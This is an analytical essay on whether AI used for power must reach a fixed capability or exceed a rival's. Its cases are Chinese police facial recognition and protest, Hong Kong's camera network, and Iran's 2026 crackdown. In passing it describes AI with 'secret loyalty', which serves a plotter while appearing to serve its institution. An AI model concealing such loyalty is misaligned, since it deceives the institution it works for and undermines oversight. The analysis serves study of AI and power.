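# Absolute and relative AI capability in domestic control and interstate rivalry

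## When AI must be good enough and when it must be better than a rival's

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to keep power over their own populations and to gain power over other states. The first use can require only that AI be good enough for the task, while the second can require that it be better than a rival's. For example, police who want to identify the people who joined a banned march from a day of camera footage need software that matches faces well enough for officers to act on the results, whether or not another country has better software. But an intelligence service that wants to enter a foreign ministry's network through a flaw in its code needs AI that finds the flaw before the ministry's AI does. If the ministry's AI finds it a week earlier and an engineer repairs it, the service can no longer get in that way, however good its own AI is.

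Whether AI must reach a fixed level of capability or surpass a rival's affects who can gain power from it. If a fixed level is enough, a government can suppress its opponents with software bought abroad, years after the inventors had it. If a lead is necessary, few governments, companies or plotters can benefit, and the list changes whenever someone overtakes. A reasonable first guess is that domestic control requires a fixed level and interstate rivalry requires a lead, though several real cases don't fit this rule neatly.

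*Absolute capability* is what an actor's AI can do, regardless of what anyone else's can do. *Relative capability* is how an actor's AI compares with that of a named opponent. The opponent must be named because the same system can be far ahead of a neighbour's and far behind a superpower's. A *threshold* is the level of capability at which a given job, such as identifying faces in a crowd, becomes possible. A *contest* is a situation whose outcome depends on how the sides compare, so equal gains on both sides do not change it.

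When one actor reaches an AI capability before another, the time between them is the first actor's *lead* and the second's *lag*. Analysts usually give the distance between the best American and Chinese models in months. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, so a system can stop being frontier AI without getting any worse. *Mature technology* is technology that many suppliers sell and that is well behind the frontier, such as camera networks with face matching. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Open weights make a given level of capability cheap to reach, but they cannot give anyone a lead, since rivals can download them too.

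### Two simple models

The threshold model fits on one line. An actor with capability C can do a job with threshold T if

C ≥ T.

Some jobs only require AI to reach a fixed capability threshold, T. AI fails at such a job below T, but once it is above T, neither further progress nor a rival's progress affects how well it does that job.

For contests, economists use formulas that turn the strength of each side into a chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, call the commonest of these the workhorse of their field. If one side has strength a and the other has strength b, the chance that the side with a wins is

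p = a^m / (a^m + b^m).

The exponent m sets how much an advantage in strength counts. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's chapter, a and b are quantities of weapons. Using them for AI capability is an analogy, since nobody can count AI capability the way they count rifles. Even for weapons, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no study that had estimated such formulas from data. The numbers that follow are therefore invented, and only their pattern matters.

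Suppose the job has a threshold of 50, m is 2, and a state has AI at 30 while its rival has AI at 50. The state cannot do the job, and its chance of winning a contest with the rival is 900 / (900 + 2,500), or about 26%. If both sides' AI doubles, the state reaches 60 and can do the job. Its rival reaches 100, so the state's chance of winning is 3,600 / (3,600 + 10,000), still about 26%. The advance has given the state new power over whoever the job is aimed at without improving its odds against its rival.

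What counts as an "equal gain" depends on the formula, however. The one above works on the ratio between the sides, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the odds alone. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set beside it a formula that works on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a))),

where e is the constant 2.718... and k does the work that m did before. Here only adding the same amount to both sides leaves the odds alone. With k at 0.05, the two formulas agree at the start of the example and then part company.

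| State and rival | State passes T = 50? | State's chance, ratio formula | State's chance, difference formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 | no | 26% | 27% |
| 60 and 100 (both double) | yes | 26% | 12% |
| 60 and 80 (both add 30) | yes | 36% | 27% |

So a weaker state that keeps pace in percentage terms may hold its ground or lose it badly, depending on which formula applies. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit fights under near-ideal conditions, such as an open battlefield and full information, and the difference formula to suit those where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor tires. He also noted that a side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio formula if its opponent commits anything, but keeps some share under the difference formula because the victor still has to find and extract the spoils.

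The exponent matters as much as the choice of formula. The state with 30 against 50 wins 37.5% of the time when m is 1, but less than 1% of the time when m is 10. Hirshleifer points out that as m grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, so the larger force is certain to win, however small its margin. At that extreme, the contest becomes a threshold test, with the rival's capability as the threshold.

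Garfinkel and Skaperdas's chapter also covers contests in which the two sides have different weights, because a defender typically has an advantage that a count of weapons leaves out. If the state with 30 is defending and has a weight of 0.8 against its rival's 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 26% to 59%. With these weights, an attacker needs twice the defender's capability to have even odds, so it can have a lead and still be more likely to lose. Another refinement, which the chapter credits to Blavatsky, allows for a draw, treated here as a win for a third player, nature, whose strength never changes. If nature's strength is 50 in the example, the state at first wins 15% of the time and 42% of fights are draws. After both sides double their capability, the state wins 22% of the time and draws fall to 16%. The rival is still about 2.8 times as likely to win as the state, but the higher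 absolute level of capability makes it more likely that one of them wins. Breaking into a well-built network may well be similar, with most attempts failing while the tools on both sides are poor.

### Why rulers need other people

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, under which an actor has power when it can get the outcomes it favours even if others resist. *Domestic control* is a ruler's power over the population, officials and armed forces of the ruler's own state. No ruler exercises it alone, because other people have to patrol the streets, keep the tax rolls and run the power stations, and they can refuse, work slowly on purpose or change sides.

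Svolik (2012), a game-theoretic study of dictatorship, divides the resulting difficulties into two problems. The problem of authoritarian control is the threat from the masses a dictator rules over, and the problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the threat from the elites the dictator rules with. They are hard to solve together because troops strong enough to put down a crowd are also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, and insiders have brought down more dictators than crowds have.

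AI helps rulers keep control mainly through *digital repression*, the use of surveillance, censorship, shutdowns and data to deter or punish opposition. Much of this seems to require only that the AI be good enough. A system that reads number plates or flags forbidden words is useful to the police if it is accurate enough. Such systems also reduce the number of people a ruler needs for surveillance, which matters to a ruler who doesn't trust those people.

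Power-sharing concerns *insiders*, the officials, officers and executives whose cooperation a ruler needs and who could remove the ruler. Stead and Hobbs list ways in which AI could weaken their hold. Heads of state have had to rely on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them, and loyal AI systems could carry out a ruler's will without them. Ordinary people have also kept a stake in their states because those states needed their labour, military service and cooperation in governing, and automation could remove each of those needs. Here too, AI seems to need only to be good enough, and the threshold may be low, because a ruler who values obedience above quality may accept a machine that does an official's job rather badly.

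Other schemes by or against insiders depend on having better AI than others do. A *coup* is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. The term includes an executive coup, in which a head of government seizes powers that the law denies them. Plotters might rely on AI with *singular loyalty*, which its makers have openly built to obey one person or small group, or with *secret loyalty*, which serves one actor while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. They might also have *exclusive access*, meaning that only a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else has. Exclusive access is by definition a lead, and here it is a lead over people in the same country, which casts some doubt on the rule that domestic control requires only a certain absolute level of AI capability.

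### When rank matters between states

Between states, the argument that relative capability matters starts from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect one from another. In the 1980s and 1990s, these scholars argued over what follows from anarchy. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states care mostly about *absolute gains*, what each gets for itself, and that international institutions can therefore help them cooperate. Realists held that states care mostly about *relative gains*, what each gets compared with the others. If an agreement brings one state 3 units of benefit and its partner 5, the first state will sign if it looks only at its own gain, but may refuse if it fears what its partner will do with the extra 2.

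Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) makes the realist case, arguing that institutionalists misunderstand how anarchy inhibits cooperation. In a passage quoted by Lieshout, Grieco argues that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large. On this view, a state's position relative to others matters in nearly every case.

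Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two actors but showed that the effect weakens greatly with more than two, because a state that turns down a good bargain with one partner falls behind all the others that accept theirs. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the debate from what states want to the constraints they face. In his model, states' concern with relative gains changes with those constraints, and many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases. Grieco, Powell and Snidal then answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), where Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons for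 states to care about a gap in gains.

Powell's approach is the most useful one for AI because it treats how much relative position matters as something to explain case by case. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller 2024) takes this approach, arguing that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment, including whether attack or defence has the advantage. The paper also identifies a limit of the usual model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two players who betray each other lose 5 apiece each round, while two who cooperate lose 1 apiece. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 under mutual betrayal and 3 under cooperation, which is the standard argument for patience. But that argument assumes there will be three rounds. If one side can eliminate the other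 in the first, the game ends before the long-run benefit of cooperation arrives.

If hospitals in two countries both get better diagnostic software, both countries benefit, and a gap between them matters little unless the leading country can turn it into force or pressure. Fear of a rival's lead makes most sense when there are two main rivals, when a temporary advantage could do lasting damage, and when the two are dividing something fixed, such as a strip of border, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other.

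A state can benefit from a military lead without fighting a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states whose arms can deter attack, take territory, and influence how the states settle their other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but the risk of war restricts how far they can go. Spending on arms for deterrence makes the status quo worth less to the state that spends, which makes the other state less secure. The other state then arms more, with the same effect on the first. If AI capability behaves like arms in this respect, a state has reason to care about its capability relative to its rival's even when neither intends to attack.

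The state with the better AI model is not always the stronger one, because what an actor can do with AI depends on what it already has and how it adapts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the assumption that whichever side adopts the most AI soonest must win. It gives the example of Germany between the world wars, which gained from motorized vehicles and radios because its army reorganised itself around them.

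### Relative to whom?

The largest complication in calling the threshold for domestic control "absolute" is that it depends on what the state's opponents do. Police who identify marchers are working against those marchers, and the threshold rises if the marchers gain AI of their own, encryption or help from abroad. Suppose the threshold for breaking up protest networks is 50 and the state's AI stands at 60. Organisers then move to encrypted messages, use AI to spot informers' accounts and get a connection from a foreign provider that the government cannot cut. If these steps raise the threshold to 65, the state can no longer break up the networks, although its own AI is as good as before.

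If citizens add h to the difficulty of controlling them, the state needs C ≥ T + h, or equivalently C − h ≥ T. Control is then a contest that depends on the difference between C and h, so equal increases in both change nothing. It looks like an absolute matter when C is so far above T that nothing citizens can plausibly do would close the gap, which may be the usual situation in a well-equipped police state. If C is 200 and T is 65, for example, citizens would have to add more than 135 to the difficulty to prevent control.

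Equal access to AI does not make the sides equal, either. Stead and Hobbs distinguish unequal access to AI from unequal advantage from it, and one of their examples of unequal advantage is a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens. A student group and an interior ministry may get the same open-weight model on the same day, but the ministry also has cameras, an identity register and prison cells. CSET likewise suggests that AI systems that need a lot of data may favour authoritarian states that already catalogue their populations. Encryption, by contrast, helps citizens. It is almost free, and better pattern recognition does not break a sound cipher, though it may help the police guess who is talking to whom.

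How capable an AI must be depends on the opponent, for insiders and foreign states alike. Officers who plan to remove a president have to beat the president's guards, and may not care who has the best AI in the world. A middling power can be years behind the frontier and still well ahead of the neighbour whose networks it wants to enter.

Any use of AI for power, then, raises three questions. What level of AI did the job require, and would mature technology have been enough? Was the opponent a crowd, the ruler's own officials or another government? Did the actor need better AI than that opponent, or would equal or worse AI have worked just as well?

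## Facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

Police forces across China bought facial recognition throughout the 2010s. The Ministry of Finance keeps a database of these public contracts, so researchers can compare police purchases with unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) does this for the whole country. It examines whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, whether owning it reduces later unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them.

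### What the police bought, and when

They measured unrest with the GDELT Project, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide, and counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases of facial recognition, they searched 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels signed between 2013 and 2019 for those awarded to any of 7,837 companies that make the technology. Police and other public security bodies signed 28,023 of these, while banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies signed 6,557. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

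The Chinese state censors news, so a count of unrest based on news reports could be misleading. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. All these counts still depend on someone reporting the event. If heavy surveillance discourages people from reporting protests as well as from joining them, part of any measured fall in unrest would reflect less reporting.

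The study compared prefectures, the administrative level between province and county, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. About 18 extra events were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then faded, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs.

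That comparison does not rule out a common cause, since a boom town might have both more protests and more money for police software. Beraja and colleagues therefore needed something that affects unrest by chance and is otherwise unrelated to police purchases, and they used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out. They took 18 weather measures, combinations of these, and a marker for days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China. LASSO, a statistical procedure, then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, and thunder on days of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest predictors.

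The unrest that these combinations predicted also led to purchases, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. As a check, Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather predicted purchases without the marker for unrest elsewhere. They found no connection, as one would expect if weather affects police purchases only through unrest.

### Whether it reduced protest

It is harder to establish whether the software works, because the police buy most where they expect most trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it in prefectures that already own more facial recognition. Without its control variables, their model is

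unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock),

where the AI stock is everything the local police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. With everything measured in standard deviations, they estimated β₂ at about 0.92 and β₃ at about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-unit rise in favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92. Where the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same rise in favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter less.

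Prefectures that had bought both software and cameras showed a larger reduction, from 0.91 to 0.34, while cameras without the software had no detectable effect. In average weather, though, a larger stock of cameras and software goes with about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest, so the model predicts a net reduction only when conditions are at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual. This pattern could arise because police buy the equipment when they expect unrest, or because the equipment helps only on days when protest is most likely.

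Unlike the weather, a local government's stock of AI isn't random, and well-run governments might both buy more AI of every kind and handle grievances better. To test this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security. If good government were the real cause, this AI should have weakened the effect of the weather just as much. The estimate was −0.04, about a fifth of the main estimate and not distinguishable from zero. Past unrest and the promotion prospects of local leaders made no noticeable difference either. These checks remove the most obvious alternative explanations, but the main estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level with some sets of controls and falls just short of it with others.

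Every prefecture could buy from the same companies, so the comparison is between police forces with more software and those with less, not between better and worse algorithms. Chinese companies made some of the most accurate face recognition software in the world, taking the top four places in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite. But the police did not need that lead to identify people in a crowd. They needed software that was accurate enough and a sufficient number of cameras, both of which Chinese companies now export.

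Beraja and colleagues see AI as one component of the state's coercive power, and warn that their findings do not mean that China's political stability rests mainly on it, at least not yet. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe surveillance since 2012 as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. A Global Voices commentary likewise argues that the cameras work together with "grid management", in which local workers each monitor a small block of residents. Since the stock of software cuts the effect of favourable weather on protest by only a quarter, other factors must account for most of the prevention of protest.

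### What surveillance replaced

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. People still have to read the results when software searches the footage.

Surveillance can also replace welfare as a way to prevent protest. In Xu's (2020) *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, people hide their opinions, so a dictator cannot tell the few radicals who are ready to organise a protest from the many moderates who might join one. Arresting people at random causes a backlash, so the dictator spends money on schools, clinics and pensions for everyone. This keeps the moderates at home and leaves the radicals without followers. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. The theory therefore predicts that better surveillance leads to more arrests of specific people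 and less welfare spending.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and keyword searches of websites. It was complete in about 40 prefectures by 2005 and in 280 others later. When a petitioner on the police blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Once the system was ready, counties spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. Xu treats these two estimates, which come from different statistical methods, as lower and upper bounds.

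The second phase added street cameras in waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared pilot counties with the rest, using 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a list kept for the US Congress. The cameras led each pilot county to arrest about 0.1 more activists a year, nearly doubling the county average of 0.13. The result held without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest. By 2017, however, the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of active dissidents to arrest or that people had learned to hide, but has no data to tell which.

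After the first phase, counties with the system increased their welfare spending by about 31 million yuan less than other counties did, while their security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. With education and agriculture included, the shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so security cannot account for all of it. Xu concludes that local governments had less need to buy support. Both findings concern counties under one central government, where local leaders want promotion and fear disorder on their watch. National dictators may well face the same choice, but Xu's data do not cover them.

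In the first phase, basic equipment such as databases, identity scanners and keyword searches was enough to change how local governments treated their opponents, several years before the police could match faces in the street.

### What the contracts did for the companies

Domestic control can also improve a country's standing in AI. Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than their earlier record predicted, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The police had paid the companies and probably given them access to large amounts of government data, which the companies could use to train products for shops and banks.

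Winning any government contract might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues also compared these firms with others whose first contracts came from different agencies in places with as much unrest. The firms working for the police still produced about 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method, though one of the estimates at the lower end is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The police contractors were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large effect given that only about 1% of such firms exported at all.

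Beraja and colleagues call this cycle, in which the government buys AI to control unrest, the purchases make the industry better, and better AI strengthens the government, an "AI-tocracy". If they are right, a government that buys AI only to meet a fixed need at home can also gain an advantage abroad. However, a count of new products is a rough measure of progress, and they acknowledge that most of the products are small improvements. They also acknowledge that they could not check whether facial recognition drew effort away from other kinds of AI. The software that sorted products into government and commercial types had a median accuracy of 72%, so the split is approximate.

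### Newer systems, and Hong Kong's cameras

All the police contracts in the study date from 2019 or earlier, and face matching is now a mature technology. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, assign such systems to a "legacy era" of AI that sorts and predicts, as opposed to current AI, which generates text and images. In the study, Beraja and colleagues sorted products with a recurrent neural network, which they described as a frontier method, but developers of language models have since largely abandoned that design for the transformer.

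The Chinese state has since added language models. Ryan and colleagues used company filings, job advertisements and procurement documents to trace their use in policing, courts and prisons. Beijing is pressing courts to use AI to draft documents and even to recommend sentences. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own platforms. AI now does much of this work, but Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still hire people for the political and cultural judgement that software lacks. These documents show what officials and companies bought or intended to do, but not whether any of it reduced dissent. Nobody has yet measured that effect for language models, as Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition.

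Chinese officials want to monitor speech, writing and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek's models and most other commercial models are not good enough in these languages, because so few customers use them that companies have little reason to pay for improvements. The state is therefore funding its own models. Even a country with leading AI companies may have to pay for the capability it wants.

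The older technology is still spreading in Hong Kong. On 16 November 2026, police there switched on facial recognition in SmartView, a camera network they launched in 2024. The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026) reports about 5,000 police cameras and 6,000 feeds from other public bodies, with a target of about 60,000 cameras by 2028. Hoje Macau's *HK* (2026) puts the budget at HK$4 billion (roughly US$510 million). Police credit the cameras with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests, all before facial recognition was available.

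The new function lets officers search stored footage for a face or ask for an alert when a certain person passes a camera. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network* reports that the police will run it only for specific searches, because they lack the computing power to run it on every camera all the time. An officer of inspector rank or above must approve each search. The police keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition records for up to 180 days. Because computing power is the constraint, the police could watch more people at once by buying more hardware, even if the software never improved.

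The police commissioner, Joe Chow, said the system would mainly help find missing people and solve serious crimes. But national security is also a permitted purpose, and the police arrested more than 10,000 people over the 2019 protests. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras* cites Eric Lai of the Georgetown Center for Asian Law, who points out that no independent watchdog effectively oversees the force. The police therefore have to enforce the approval rules on themselves. The function has only just come into service, so nothing published so far shows how the police have used it against protesters.

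### False alarms and missed organisers

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI helps autocrats less than people assume. Any system that looks for dangerous people needs a cutoff for raising an alarm. If the cutoff is low, the police accuse many innocent people and cause resentment, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and claim that better AI cannot remove it.

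The dilemma is sharpest when the people the police want are rare. Imagine a city of 10 million with 1,000 protest organisers, and software that detects 99% of organisers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 residents, which is 9,999 people. The share of flags that are correct is

990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%.

About ten of every eleven people on the list are innocent, even though the software is wrong about only one resident in a thousand.

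Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Processing power cannot change the number of organisers, but the false alarm rate can fall. Suppose the software gives everyone a score, and the scores of organisers and of other residents each follow a bell curve. In a strong system, the two curves are 5.4 standard deviations apart, which produces the figures above. In a weak system, they are only 2 apart, so many ordinary residents look like organisers. Moving the cutoff score has these effects.

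| Innocent people flagged | Organisers the strong system finds (of 1,000) | Organisers the weak system finds (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 999 | 372 |
| 9,999 | 990 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 955 | 43 |
| 100 | 875 | 12 |

In both columns, flagging fewer innocent people means missing more organisers, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue. Better AI can make this trade-off much less severe, but it does not remove it. If police with the strong system cut false flags from 9,999 to 100, they still find 875 organisers, and about nine in ten flags are correct. With the weak system, the same cut would leave them finding only 12.

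How good the software can become depends on what the police ask it to do. It can keep improving at recognising faces already on file, because each match is either right or wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for this, and for filtering predictable content and sorting leads for officers, but they doubt that it can pick out future troublemakers among millions of people with no record. Someone who has not yet decided to organise a march may have left no sign of it in any database, in which case a better model would not help. Most of the uses that Beraja and colleagues mention, such as identifying faces at a protest and tracking people already under suspicion, are of the easier kind, which may be why software from the 2010s could have an effect despite the dilemma.

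People also switch to private chats and coded language once they know what the system detects, and in 2019 Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. These countermeasures mean the police need a more capable system. When asked whether SmartView can recognise people in masks, Chow refused to give technical details, saying that criminals could exploit them. So far the public's methods have been cheap and low-tech, and the police can counter many of them by adding data from sources such as tickets, phones and identity checks. The police need to stay ahead of their own citizens, which is much easier than staying ahead of another government's engineers.

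Improving accuracy also does not correct errors that come from local officials' reports. Officials in China suffer when their district looks unstable, so they may suppress alarms, or inflate them when Beijing wants vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system trained on such reports gives leaders a false picture that looks precise. This is a strong argument against using AI to predict unrest, but a much weaker one against using it to find a person whose photograph the police already have.

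### Whether rulers mind the errors

A ruler may not want to fix the errors if they cause the government little trouble. In the example, the police receive 10,989 flags. If an officer can check 20 a day, clearing them takes about 550 working days, or one month for 25 officers. A city of 10 million can manage that once. But if the software makes new judgements every day and keeps wrongly flagging different people, the police need about 550 officers who do nothing else. Ryan and colleagues expect language models to reduce the need for human censors, and the models might also take over part of this checking.

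Chinese regulators take censorship very seriously, but they still accept some error. Under a 2025 national standard for generative AI that Ryan and colleagues describe, companies must check by hand at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and 96% must comply with the rules on content. Mistakes about people do more harm, but how much depends on what the police do next. Someone whose messages are read more closely after a flag may never find out, but if the police knock on the door, the neighbours will know too. Detaining an innocent person can also frighten others into staying at home, so some rulers may not regard it as a pure loss.

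Anastasopoulos and Lian's case for a backlash therefore depends on people noticing the errors. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that authoritarian governments largely conceal the repressive side of digital control and use propaganda to make the rest seem normal. However, in the theoretical model of Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also stimulate dissent when citizens have access to public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate.

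Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's covid controls as their main example of errors that everyone could see. From 2020, a phone app gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. Some people received a red code by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. In November that year, people in several cities demonstrated against the controls, many holding blank sheets of paper, and in December the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

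The covid protests are good evidence that a visible and arbitrary system can anger enough people to force a change of policy. They are weaker evidence about police software. The health codes applied to nearly everybody, the protesters were as angry about lockdowns as about algorithms, and the Henan incident was deliberate abuse, which a more accurate app would not have prevented. Facial recognition aimed at a few thousand suspects gives most residents no such grievance. Beijing dropped the covid restrictions but kept its means of surveillance, and the authorities later detained or pressured some of the protesters.

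## Iran's crackdown of January 2026 with imported technology

In China, police software made local protests somewhat less frequent. Iran's government faced protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026 and ended them within a week of their peak by shooting into crowds and cutting off communications. It had been buying Chinese surveillance equipment for about fifteen years, but there is much less evidence about the equipment's role in the crackdown than about the role of the shootings.

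### From strikes to mass arrests

On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops to protest against inflation and the fall of the rial, Iran's currency. The UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), a digest of news and monitoring reports for officials who decide asylum claims, traces how the protests spread. Two American research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project, counted 31 protests on 31 December and 70 on 2 January. Crowds began to call for an end to clerical rule. On 3 January Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said that rioters "must be put in their place", and verified footage shows officers using more force from that day. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) reports that security forces had killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders by 3 January.

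The protests peaked on 8 January. That afternoon the country's internet connections dropped to almost nothing, and by evening most telephone lines had stopped working too. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022 later interviewed 73 people and examined videos, medical records and satellite images. It found that security forces fired from rooftops into crowds and killed on a large scale in every province, according to *UN* (2026), the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary of the mission's report.

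Most of the killing took place over two days. Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Norway, has identified more than 4,200 of the dead and could date most of the deaths. *More than 4,200 killed in the suppression of Iran's January protests*, published in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that 91% of the dated deaths, or 3,356, occurred on 8 or 9 January. Witnesses told the group that many people who went out on the 9th did not know how many had died the night before. The blackout hid the killing from foreigners, and it probably also slowed the spread of the fear that would have kept some Iranians at home.

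The two American groups recorded 116 protests in their 9 January update, 22 on 11 January and none on 14 January. They missed some protests because of the blackout, but people inside Iran also described quiet streets. Security forces set up checkpoints, searched phones and demanded the names and addresses of wounded patients from private hospitals. The US-registered Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had counted 24,669 arrests by about 19 January and 42,324 by the 27th, though some of the increase may be earlier arrests that came to light as phone lines reopened. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that the authorities executed at least 29 men between March and August after rushed trials, and that more than 70 other people were still at risk.

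### Who counted the dead

The highest estimate of the death toll is more than ten times the lowest. Iran Human Rights gives the government's figure in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) and its own early count in *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026). HRANA's count and the highest estimate come from the Wikipedia article *2025–2026 Iranian protests*. The Home Office and Asharq Al-Awsat report the other figures.

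| Who gives the figure | Dead | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Official records |
| Iran Human Rights, 14 January | at least 3,428 | Mostly deaths registered on 8–12 January, from sources in the health ministry |
| Iran Human Rights, September | more than 4,200 | Victims identified one by one |
| Unnamed Iranian official, to Reuters, 18 January | at least 5,000 | Deaths the authorities had verified, including about 500 security personnel |
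| HRANA, 5 February | 7,015 | Confirmed deaths, with 11,744 more cases under review |
| Iran International, a London-based broadcaster, 13 January | at least 12,000 | Sources in the president's office and the Supreme National Security Council |
| Source inside Iran, to CBS News, 13 January | 12,000 to 20,000 | Activists' compilation of reports from medical officials |
| Time, the Guardian and Iran International, late January | 30,000 to 36,500 | Local health officials |

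Iran Human Rights and HRANA count only deaths they can confirm, so their figures are minimums. Families who feared the police or could not get online had trouble reporting their dead. The higher figures are estimates by anonymous officials and medical staff, and outsiders cannot check their methods. Iran Human Rights found that the government's list, from the president's office, omits 27 people named on provincial lists and 20 more named by state media. The UN mission gave no total, but it had strong grounds to believe that the true number was significantly higher than the government's. Even the government's figure exceeds the official toll of any earlier protests since the 1979 revolution.

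### What the security forces used

The security forces killed people with old weapons, none of which requires AI. Amnesty identified the forces as the Revolutionary Guards (a military force separate from the regular army), their Basij militia, the police and plain-clothes agents. Verified videos show them firing rifles and shotguns loaded with metal pellets. One Tehran hospital treated more than 700 people for eye injuries in three days. Iran Human Rights says in *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* (2026) that it also has evidence of mounted machine guns, including the DShK, a Soviet design from the 1930s.

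The blackout depended more on control of the network than on advanced technology. Iran had already cut off the internet during protests in 2019 and 2022, but banks and local apps still worked then, and people could get around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where traffic is going. Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, calls the 2026 blackout far more severe. It disabled even the National Information Network, Iran's domestic version of the internet, while officials went on using X and Telegram. Later in January, the authorities reportedly let holders of commercial cards go online under supervision at chambers of commerce for about 20 minutes a day. Such exceptions take more skill than a total shutdown because the network has to distinguish between users, but they do not require frontier AI.

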